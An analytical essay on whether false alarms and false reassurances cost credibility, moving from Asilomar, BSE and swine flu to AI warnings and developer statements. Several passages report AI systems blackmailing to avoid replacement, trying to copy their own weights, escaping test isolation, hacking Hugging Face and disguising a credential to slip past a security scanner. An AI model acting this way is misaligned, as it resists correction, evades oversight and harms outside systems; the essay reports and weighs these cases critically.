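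The scientists who raised the alarm nevertheless kept their standing in the profession. Berg won a Nobel prize in 1980 for his work on recombinant DNA, and Asilomar became a standard example of scientific responsibility. The prize rewarded his research, so it shows only that the false alarm did not ruin him. Berg later argued that the scientists' restraint had won them the public's trust, but he was not a neutral judge, and the claim rests on commentary.

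Greenpeace had stated a tonnage, whereas Berg and his colleagues said in their letter that a danger was possible and that they didn't know how large it was. Later evidence answered their question without contradicting them, and they helped loosen the rules they had asked for. Watson could fairly say they had asked for too much caution, but not that they had claimed to know something false.

### How many false alarms there really were

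Four cases can't show how often warnings turn out to be false. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 cases in which, according to critics, governments had regulated something harmless as a precaution. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists had since become highly confident (at least 67% on the scale used) that the suspected danger did not exist. Four of the 88 met this standard. Adding up their full list gives these totals.

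| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, breast implants, BSE |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, global warming, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| No one regulated | 11 | Vaccines and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
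| Avoiding one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, corn blight |

The finding is useful mainly against the critics. Most of the 88 examples came from a few books by people who opposed this kind of regulation and presumably picked their best cases, yet at least 28 of those examples were real dangers. But the 88 are not a random sample of all the alarms ever raised, so 4 out of 88 is not an estimate of how often alarms are false.

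The definition also keeps the number low because it excludes alarms that regulators ignored, however wrong they were. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism therefore isn't among the four. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise the total to 15, which is too many because one of them concerns the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If every unsettled case also turned out to be harmless, the total would be 47, or just over half.

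Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they debated this with a critic, Cox, in 2007. They clearly favor precaution, concluding that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and suggesting that some industries deliberately claim over-regulation to protect their products. Another chapter of the same European Environment Agency publication, *More or less precaution?*, blames vested interests for much of the opposition to precaution. This doesn't make the four verdicts wrong, but researchers less sympathetic to precaution would probably have moved some of the unsettled cases into the bottom row.

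Their review measures whether regulation was justified and, except in the case of swine flu, includes little about who lost credibility. In 1976 twelve soldiers at an American army base caught a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but by mid-December officials had received 107 reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. They stopped the programme after vaccinating about 40 million people. The press accused them of incompetence, more than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the director of the government's disease control centre lost his job.

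People might have forgiven the error, because the virus looked dangerous and every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. But officials had presented the experts as more united than they were. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and according to the minutes his colleagues never really discussed the idea. In the nuclear plant experiment, by contrast, the open false alarm had apparently hurt nobody.

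The scare over vaccines and autism also did harm by lowering vaccination rates in Britain. It began in 1998 with Andrew Wakefield's study of twelve children. Ten of his co-authors withdrew their support for the study's conclusion in 2004, and Britain's medical regulator struck him off in 2010 for dishonesty and other misconduct, but he kept a following among people who distrust vaccines.

### What the cases suggest about AI

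In the disputes over beef and the Brent Spar, the reassurers seem to have lost more trust than the advocate, and for longer. That supports Sandman and the rival hypothesis that audiences forgive false alarms more readily than false reassurances. But the misplaced confidence in beef was part of a disaster that killed people, while Greenpeace's sampling error hurt no one. When a false alarm did cause injury, as with the swine flu vaccine, those responsible faced serious consequences. The public may therefore care more about how much harm an error does than about whether it leaned towards safety. If so, AI advocates could lose more trust than Greenpeace did if they persuade a government to delay something that would have saved lives.

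How speakers handled doubt also seems to have mattered. Berg's group stated its uncertainty and kept its reputation. Greenpeace dropped its caveat, and the British government knew that scientists had become more worried but didn't say so. These cases are few and were chosen because they are famous, so they can only suggest a pattern, but it agrees with the experiments on confident witnesses and concealed errors.

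The outcome could be different for AI because developers warn about their own products while also reassuring people about them. Shell never warned anyone about the Brent Spar, and British ministers spent six years playing down BSE. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the break-in contradicted the company's claim to have isolated them but supported its warnings about what such agents can do. People might trust OpenAI's reassurances less and its warnings more, and neither earlier dispute shows how that would work out.

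By 2003 the British public had known environmental groups for decades, and about two-thirds of people trusted them. Most people, by contrast, have probably never heard of an AI safety organisation, so an organisation's first well-publicised mistake could decide what they think of it.

Greenpeace's mistake was also partly due to limited access. Shell owned the buoy, so the activists had to occupy it and take what samples they could, and when they tried two other tanks, they found the vents blocked with sludge. Sandman advises companies in this position to invite their critics to help design the test and to agree beforehand which results would count as serious. Shell hired independent surveyors after it had already lost the argument, and they quickly corrected both sides. AI developers similarly control access to their unreleased models, so advocates who want to quantify the danger often have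 to estimate it from what the companies publish. Some of those estimates will be badly wrong, and the company will usually be best able to prove it.

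## AI warnings accused of overclaiming, and what they cost

Greenpeace got its own figure wrong, but many of the AI warnings that critics cite as false alarms came from people outside any campaign, including a Google engineer and an air force officer. If listeners blame advocates for all of these warnings, advocates lose credibility over other people's mistakes. The table sorts four well-known cases by speaker.

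| Warning | Speaker | Disputed claim | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | A text generator was too risky to release in full | OpenAI released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| LaMDA, 2022 | Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer | A chatbot system had become sentient | Google called the claim "wholly unfounded" |
| The rogue drone, 2023 | Colonel Tucker Hamilton, US Air Force | A drone in a simulation had killed its operator | Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment |
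| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Anthropic, then journalists | An AI model would blackmail people to avoid replacement | Anthropic had staged the situation and said so, and other researchers criticised the methods of such studies |

None of these speakers was an advocate, though the distinction isn't always clear. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, now runs Anthropic and often warns about AI. Advocates also accuse others of overclaiming. Jones, writing for Pull the Plug, accused company staff such as Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic because he feared AI would wipe out humanity.

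### The model OpenAI kept back

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, though OpenAI admitted that it sometimes described fires burning under water. In February 2019 the company released only a much smaller version. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. The announcement never uses the phrase "too dangerous to release", which later became the usual summary of it.

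The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who work on language processing had reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was trying to get media attention.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November. By then its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, but no actual misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version 6.72, so withholding the full model had protected people from very little.

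OpenAI's warning was at most a mild false alarm. The company had said that misuse was possible, which was true, and the evidence that misuse was rare comes mostly from months when outsiders couldn't use the full model. OpenAI also noted that others had released larger models since August, so anyone determined to produce fake text had alternatives.

The GPT-2 episode came up again after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* described this as the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2, and reported that security experts took the model's abilities seriously but that some doubted the most alarming claims. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalled that the industry had scoffed in 2019, but argued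 that Anthropic now had real evidence, since the model had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?*, an article from The Economist, also began with GPT-2 and Amodei's part in it, but concluded that his warnings "should not be dismissed".

After Anthropic added safeguards to the model and put it on sale, Marcus accused the company in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* of repeating OpenAI's 2019 routine and playing the media "like a fiddle". His criticism has some force, because a company gets attention by calling its product dangerous. But the warning was about the model without those safeguards, so the later release doesn't prove the warning false.

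In 2026, critics compared the new warning to the one about GPT-2, but journalists still took the new one seriously. Unlike the GPT-2 announcement, it described flaws that other people could check. Four articles can't show how readers reacted, and nobody seems to have measured how the GPT-2 warning affected OpenAI's credibility.

### The engineer and the colonel

Blake Lemoine exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA, an unreleased Google conversational system, and came to believe that it was conscious. CNN (2022) reported that Google put him on leave in June 2022 and later fired him for violating its employment and data security policies. Google said in a statement that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews (Engadget, *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*).

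Some of Google's critics, who might have been Lemoine's allies on other questions, also rejected his claim. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whom Google had fired, explained that such systems model how people express intentions in text and don't develop any of their own. Marcus, who wants society to work much harder on AI safety, called the claim "nonsense on stilts".

Lemoine suffered the worst visible consequences of the four speakers, but Google said it dismissed him for his conduct, so it's hard to say how much he lost for being wrong. His alarm was also unusual because the possible victim was the machine.

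In 2023 Colonel Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes his description of a drone that killed its operator for getting in the way of its objective. In his account, trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

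Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traced the story from the society's report of the summit to social media. By 2 June the society had added Hamilton's correction to its website, and The War Zone added it to its article. The thought experiment had come from outside the military.

Hamilton's point, that people shouldn't rely too much on AI, was reasonable. Programs that learn by maximising a score do find tricks that their trainers never intended. He could have cited a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting bonus targets instead of finishing the race. By presenting an imagined event as real, he made it easy for sceptics to dismiss the real problem along with the story.

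He also corrected himself quickly, as Greenpeace did. No survey seems to have measured whether people trusted the Air Force or AI warnings less afterwards.

### Blackmail in an invented office

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test of Claude Opus 4, then its newest model. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it with another model, and revealing that the engineer was having an affair. When the emails suggested that the replacement shared Opus 4's values, Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic said it had deliberately left the model few options besides blackmail or accepting its replacement. In June it reported similar tests of 16 models from several companies, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

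The 84% therefore describes what the model did in one extreme situation. If, to use an invented number, one conversation in a million put the model in that situation, it would attempt blackmail less than once per million conversations on average. Saying only that Claude blackmails people when they threaten to replace it leaves out the condition needed to interpret the 84%.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argued that studies of scheming by AI models often relied on anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions and used words that assume the model has a human-like mind. It was written by researchers led by Christopher Summerfield, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangers. They compared the studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some psychologists believed their apes were forming sentences, until Herbert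 Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that Nim was mostly copying or responding to his teachers.

The model did write the threats, so their criticism doesn't show that the test results were false. A real engineer who received such a threat would care little whether the sender had a mind. The criticism matters more for predicting what models will do elsewhere. If the model was completing a story supplied by the emails, it could behave very differently in an ordinary office.

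A campaigner made a similar omission with another study. In December 2024 researchers published experiments in which an Anthropic model, facing retraining that conflicted with its values, sometimes tried to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An anonymous account that posts memes about AI risk wrote that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its weights, and called this a very clear warning sign. It left out that the researchers had set up the situation. One of them complained that the post implied a real escape attempt, but a reader replied that the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word. This is probably the clearest overclaim by an advocate among these examples, though it was based on real results.

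### The search for failed predictions

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing systems and the world did not end. The following month Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who shares the advocates' worries, published the results of her search for the predictions that had supposedly failed.

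She first looked at the accusations, and none of the examples she collected cited a specific prediction. Some cited calls for regulation instead, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, or a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. She found that neither gave a date or called the models of the day an immediate danger. Others accused Geoffrey Hinton of crying wolf, but in 2023 he had predicted that smarter-than-human AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail until 2043.

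She then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of catastrophe that had since proved wrong, and nobody sent one that met her standard. But fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of her followers agreed with her about AI, and she judged the replies herself by a standard she admitted was high. Her search is decent evidence that critics repeat the accusation without checking it, but much weaker evidence that no failed predictions exist.

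The search would be more convincing if someone first chose a list of advocates, then collected everything they had published over several years and had two people with opposing views count the forecasts whose dates had passed. It should also cover the period since January 2025. A few months after Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, the scenario *AI 2027* imagined superhuman AI arriving in 2027, although its authors didn't claim to be certain of the date.

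She conceded some mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict rules for models whose training took between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rules included outside audits and a commitment to withdraw any model that its developer couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, estimated that training Meta's Llama 2-70B had taken more than 10²³ operations. Meta had already let people download that model in the summer of 2023, so it couldn't have withdrawn it from everyone who had a copy. She also mentioned a claim that the protest group StopAI had wanted all models above the same threshold deleted because they risked causing extinction, and had later removed this from its website. She couldn't verify the claim, though it wouldn't have surprised her.

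Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes a call for regulation from a prediction. She is right that people insure against fires they don't expect, but by the cost-loss rule, a call for a precaution still implies a minimum probability of danger. If a rule costs $100 million and a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, the rule is worthwhile even at odds of one in ten million, provided it would prevent the catastrophe. A model turning out to be harmless would hardly disprove so small a probability. The same calculation, though, would justify almost any rule against almost any imagined catastrophe, so an advocate who relies on it needs other grounds for choosing one threshold over another. The Future Society's lower limit looked arbitrary within months, and such choices can make officials doubt an advocate's judgement even if no prediction has failed.

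She also examined the complaint that people greet every new technology as the end of the world. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers protested against overhead electric wires after fatal accidents, but she found no serious claim that either would destroy humanity. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed he was wrong and explained why. AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction, so they can't reassure people in the same way.

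She advised advocates to stress uncertainty, present policies as protection against possible disasters, and make fewer forecasts. Making fewer forecasts would protect them from embarrassment, but would also leave them without a record that anyone could score. One reader objected that hedged language never produces urgent action, and that only technical people would punish overconfidence. The witness experiments give some reason to doubt the second claim, because participants without special training also punished overconfidence.

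Hastings-Woodhouse, part of the AI safety community, wrote that critics could fairly say it had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity doesn't appear within ten years at most.

### Officials who believe half the warning

Casey Mock and Gary Marcus made a different complaint in March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Amodei had resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human supervision, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to OpenAI instead. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes much of Mock's essay on the dispute. Mock argues that people worried about AI had told everyone for years that whoever controlled it would control the future. He compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who is driven past a McDonald's after seeing endless advertisements for Happy Meals.

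Marcus agreed that the loudest pessimists had given AI companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to think the technology was essential to the nation's survival. He also feared that their exaggeration would drown out calmer forecasts and distract people from present harms such as cybercrime and fake pornography.

Mock also says these people's predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception", which fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument. If officials had stopped believing the warnings, the warnings wouldn't have made them want the technology. He describes an audience that believed AI was powerful but ignored the request for caution. An advocate can therefore fail without losing credibility, because listeners act on a different part of the message.

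It's hard to know how much advocates influenced Hegseth. The Pentagon has its own reasons to want new technology, and AI companies' marketing reaches far more people than campaigners can. Marcus himself says only that the hype was "perhaps" part of the explanation.

In the summer of 2025 he gave a more specific reason for thinking the predictions wrong, writing that forecasts of AGI within two to three years didn't pass "the sniff test" because AI models still broke the rules of chess and struggled to tell the time. He may well be right, but those forecasts can't be checked until 2027 or 2028. He had also written that he could hardly find a field in which such models acted without human intervention, a claim that became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A fair comparison would also count sceptics' statements that go out of date.

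### Whether ridicule outlasts the mistake

*The Lemoine Effect*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how an early false alarm could harm later, better ones. The most easily alarmed person raises the alarm first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it, and others correctly dismiss it. When the technology improves, people keep dismissing the same concern because they've learned to think it silly.

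The first step, a false alarm, is almost certain to happen. Suppose 100 people are watching for a danger that hasn't arrived, and each has a 1% chance per year of mistakenly announcing it. The chance of at least one false alarm is 63% in the first year and 99% within five years. A sensible listener would therefore expect the first alarm to be false and would learn almost nothing from it about the other 99 people. The argument works only if listeners are less sensible than this and hold one person's mistake against the whole subject.

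They might do so, since trust in doctors as a group fell a little after one doctor's mistake. But the events after Lemoine's dismissal don't fit the argument well. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and that OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to acknowledge the debate without taking a side. They see this as companies suppressing awkward statements. Yet three years earlier Google had called the idea wholly unfounded, so the official position had moved towards taking it seriously. In 2025 Anthropic also began a research programme on the welfare of AI models. Lemoine may not deserve credit for this, but his case evidently didn't end the discussion.

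Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples of dangerous behaviour. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, and an AI system from Sakana tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. They say the world did nothing in response, though they accept that these systems were weak and that nobody knows whether such models were deceiving people or acting out a role. The Hugging Face attack was much larger, and commentators did react to it, although most people had ignored years of smaller incidents.

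In 2023, prominent scientists and executives endorsed warnings about extinction. Some people who shared the advocates' worries feared that if nothing terrible had happened by about 2028, leaders who had listened would feel foolish, perhaps just as the danger was becoming real. Others replied that AI would have changed so much by then that nobody would find the worry silly. Polls so far support the second view.

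### What the polls measure

In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of US voters said that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same as in August 2025. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected Americans, all of which found more negative than positive views. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio of more than five to one was up from about two to one in 2021. Concern differed fairly little between Republicans (49%) and Democrats (56%).

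Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. He concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. The answers roughly imply that, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, especially when a pollster has just suggested it. The 73% and the Reuters/Ipsos 62% come from different questions, so comparing them can't show whether opinion changed.

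These results count against Roose's claim if he meant the general public. If the public were discounting warnings about AI, people should have become less worried, and they haven't. He may have been describing people in the technology industry, who pay more attention to individual forecasts.

Belief in danger from AI is a poor measure of trust in the people who warn about it. People can worry about AI because of a film, a bad experience with a chatbot or a developer's own warnings, without having an opinion of any advocate. They can also think that advocates exaggerate and still believe there is some danger. Similarly, most Britons in 1999 distrusted the government on food safety but did not distrust the food itself.

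Opposing changes in opinion can also cancel out and leave a poll figure steady. Between the two Reuters/Ipsos polls, the disappointing reception of GPT-5 gave people a reason to doubt the warnings, and the Hugging Face attack gave them a reason to believe them. If the first had persuaded 5% of people to stop worrying and the second had persuaded another 5% to start, the polls would show no change. Polls of about a thousand people also have a margin of error of around three points each, so a small loss would not show up.

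No national poll seems to have asked people how far they trust AI safety organisations to tell the truth, let alone before and after a disputed warning. The MORI poll that compared environmental groups, scientists and the government is a usable model. An AI version would need to describe each kind of speaker, since few people could name a safety organisation. It would also need to ask about AI companies separately, or respondents might blame advocates for OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2.

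### Standing with officials and the press

Officials have more influence over AI than most poll respondents, and the evidence on whether AI warnings have lost credibility with them is mixed. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan cited GPT-5 in August 2025 to dismiss the pessimists, but neither was known for sharing their concerns about AI, so the pessimists may have had little credibility with them to lose.

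California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is a better test because he had to decide on a bill that advocates wanted. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which Mock criticises for putting theoretical future harms ahead of present ones. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, but he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He seems to have accepted the warning while rejecting the first remedy, though lobbying by AI companies may explain the milder law just as well as doubts about the advocates' judgement.

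Journalists also reacted to the same events differently from the White House. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in *The Atlantic* two weeks after GPT-5's release, Wong (2025) wrote that the industry's apocalyptic voices were becoming more panicked and "harder to dismiss". This suggests Wong did not think their predictions had just failed, though many of the magazine's readers may have disagreed.

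## AI developers' reassurances that events contradicted, and what they cost

Harm from an AI system is evidence of a false reassurance only if the developer had told the public beforehand that the system was safe. Critics of AI companies can overlook this, just as critics of AI safety advocates often allege failed predictions without naming one. A false reassurance mainly casts doubt on a company's competence. A company that promised to do something and later changed its mind has withdrawn a promise, which mainly casts doubt on its commitment. A company that learned of an incident and kept quiet for weeks has disclosed it late, which mainly casts doubt on its openness.

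### What OpenAI said before the break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI claimed that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment", in the same announcement in which it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The claim therefore could not have falsely reassured anyone before the attack. The attack was still a miss, but whether it also contradicted a public assurance depends on what OpenAI had said in the preceding weeks.

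| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's public statements | Events inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team saw agents reach the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below the company's Critical level for hacking ability | |
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 1 July | An engineer explained in a talk how the company isolates its agents | |
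| 9 July | In tests, the GPT-5.6 models could not attack well-defended targets on their own | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 19 July | | Agents broke into some of OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | A long-running model had not seriously evaded its safeguards since its return to internal use | |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the attack | |

The assurance that comes closest to being contradicted is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the new models. One way for a model to reach Critical, the top level in OpenAI's risk framework, is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. OpenAI wrote that its models had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. Two days later the attack on Hugging Face began, and according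 to Axios the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers.

An expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of the framework, the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about this. It called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It had described what happened in its tests, and had warned in the June launch post that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model. The attacking models included GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main one was an unreleased research model that the system card didn't cover. It is also debatable whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target.

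Outside testers had partly supported OpenAI's rating. The security firm Irregular found that Sol still had limitations against hardened targets. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the previous model, and concluded that Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks.

The assurance was therefore defensible if read narrowly but easy to misread, rather like the earthquake commission's statement at L'Aquila. Customers who read the card learned what three products could do, but the greater danger came from a model OpenAI hadn't released.

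OpenAI's most specific public account of how it isolates its agents, the 1 July talk described by The Stack, was also cautious. The engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj said OpenAI ran each agent in its own small virtual computer, which made escape much harder but not impossible. According to OpenAI, the weakness was elsewhere in its systems. Bhardwaj also told the audience that when a company suffers a security breach, "you lose trust once and it's very hard to regain".

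The system card also has a section on security controls, but it covers the theft of customer data or the models. Before July, OpenAI seems to have made no public promise that its test agents couldn't escape.

### The day before the disclosure

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is harder to defend. It concerns a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model bypassed restrictions to post its results on a public website and disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI stopped using the model, added monitoring and then restored access. It reported seeing no "serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since.

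This statement may be accurate, because it covers one model in everyday use and not the agents in the hacking tests. The post was also unusually frank about what had gone wrong. But OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack the next day, and readers who saw both announcements could hardly be expected to distinguish the two sets of safeguards. Agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July, although it isn't clear whether the people who wrote the post knew.

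Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted on the blog thezvi, said of the post that the solution was "neither alarmism nor complacency". The advice was sensible, but it was bound to sound complacent because the attack was about to become public.

### What the company already knew

OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June the monitoring tool led them to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In its August report, OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

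OODA Loop relays a Financial Times report, based on more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, that testing and security staff were "freaked out" by the attack but not surprised. Some of these people said the company had been warned that its training methods could lead to such an incident. Unnamed sources are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own admission, but both indicate that the danger was visible before July, not only in hindsight.

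The word "unprecedented" was therefore a fair description of the attack's scale, but misleading if it implied that nobody could have expected the attack. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described it more neutrally, saying that the company had had "a significant security incident" during testing (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

OpenAI's case falls between the concealed miss and the open miss in the nuclear plant experiment. It said nothing publicly about the May escapes until August, but then disclosed them itself, along with the decision to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that even Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's collaboration. His praise may have been sincere, but he also had reason to reassure his own customers.

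Outsiders could check only part of the August account. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, and they produced 91 pages. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which includes the attack but not the May escapes, the June alert or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's word for what it knew beforehand, and whether the company was honest depends on what it knew.

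A clearer case of false reassurance came in September, when an agent got online 33 days after OpenAI published its plan for isolating risky experiments. The plan wasn't a guarantee, but OpenAI had offered it as its answer to the July failure, which makes the second failure harder to excuse than the first.

### Late disclosures

Another case involves access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, between ten days and about six weeks later. On 6 October its response was called "not good enough". OpenAI doesn't seem to have told Australians beforehand that its systems would stay out of such portals, so the complaint is about its silence rather than a false reassurance.

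That silence could still mislead people. In August OpenAI published its plan for isolating experiments and a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack, so readers might have assumed they now knew the worst. How misleading the silence was depends on when in August the company learned about Medicare.

OpenAI excused its silence over the German wiki forum by citing the lack of a reporting standard. That excuse works less well for Medicare, because a company can tell a victim privately without deciding what to publish.

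Google confirmed in September 2026 that intrusions took place in May. No earlier Google statement seems to have ruled such intrusions out, so this too is a late disclosure rather than a contradicted reassurance. The gap of about four months looks worse than OpenAI's, but comparing them would be unfair without knowing when Google found out. Companies also usually get less credit for confirming something than for volunteering it, since a confirmation suggests that someone else had already asked.

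In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Companies that come forward after a rival's exposure probably lose less trust than the rival did, because people have already heard the worst version of the story. But the timing makes it hard to know whether Anthropic and Meta would have disclosed the hacks otherwise.

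### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and said the policy required it to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In this case, Anthropic withdrew a promise by openly changing its policy. It had not claimed that something was safe. No one has shown that the condition for a pause had already been met when the policy changed. If the condition had been met, Anthropic would have broken the promise outright.

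Anthropic's original pledge to pause was valuable because it applied even in a close race, when pausing could lose the company its customers. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without losing much, so the exception Anthropic added kept the promise mainly for the cases in which it would be easiest to keep. The company could reply that a pause by one developer does little good if less careful rivals carry on. That may be right, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, so people who relied on the original pledge can reasonably ask why the company made it.

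The withdrawal should matter most to people who had used the pledge to judge Anthropic, such as researchers choosing an employer and officials deciding whether voluntary commitments are enough. Most of the public had probably never heard of the pledge.

### What the public thought already

Americans distrusted AI companies long before any of these events. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that in July 2023, 82% of 1,001 US voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. YouGov ran the survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates caution, so the wording of the questions may have favoured that view.

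Three years later, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The change from 82% to 73% doesn't show that distrust fell, because the 2023 survey asked voters about executives making the rules, while the 2026 poll asked all adults about the companies' efforts. Someone can think that no company should write its own rules and still believe that a particular company is careful.

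The other recent surveys asked different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, who tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share who hold that view at 64%, but this is an opinion about speed, not about anyone's honesty.

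YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) is better worded for measuring credibility, because it has people rate the leaders of major AI companies without mentioning regulation or danger. But YouGov asked the question in November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, so the answers can't show what the attack changed.

On the one Reuters/Ipsos question that allows a comparison over time, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Each poll had a margin of error of about three points, so the rise could easily be chance. The September interviews ended on the 20th, the day OpenAI's agent got online again, so the poll doesn't measure any reaction to the second failure.

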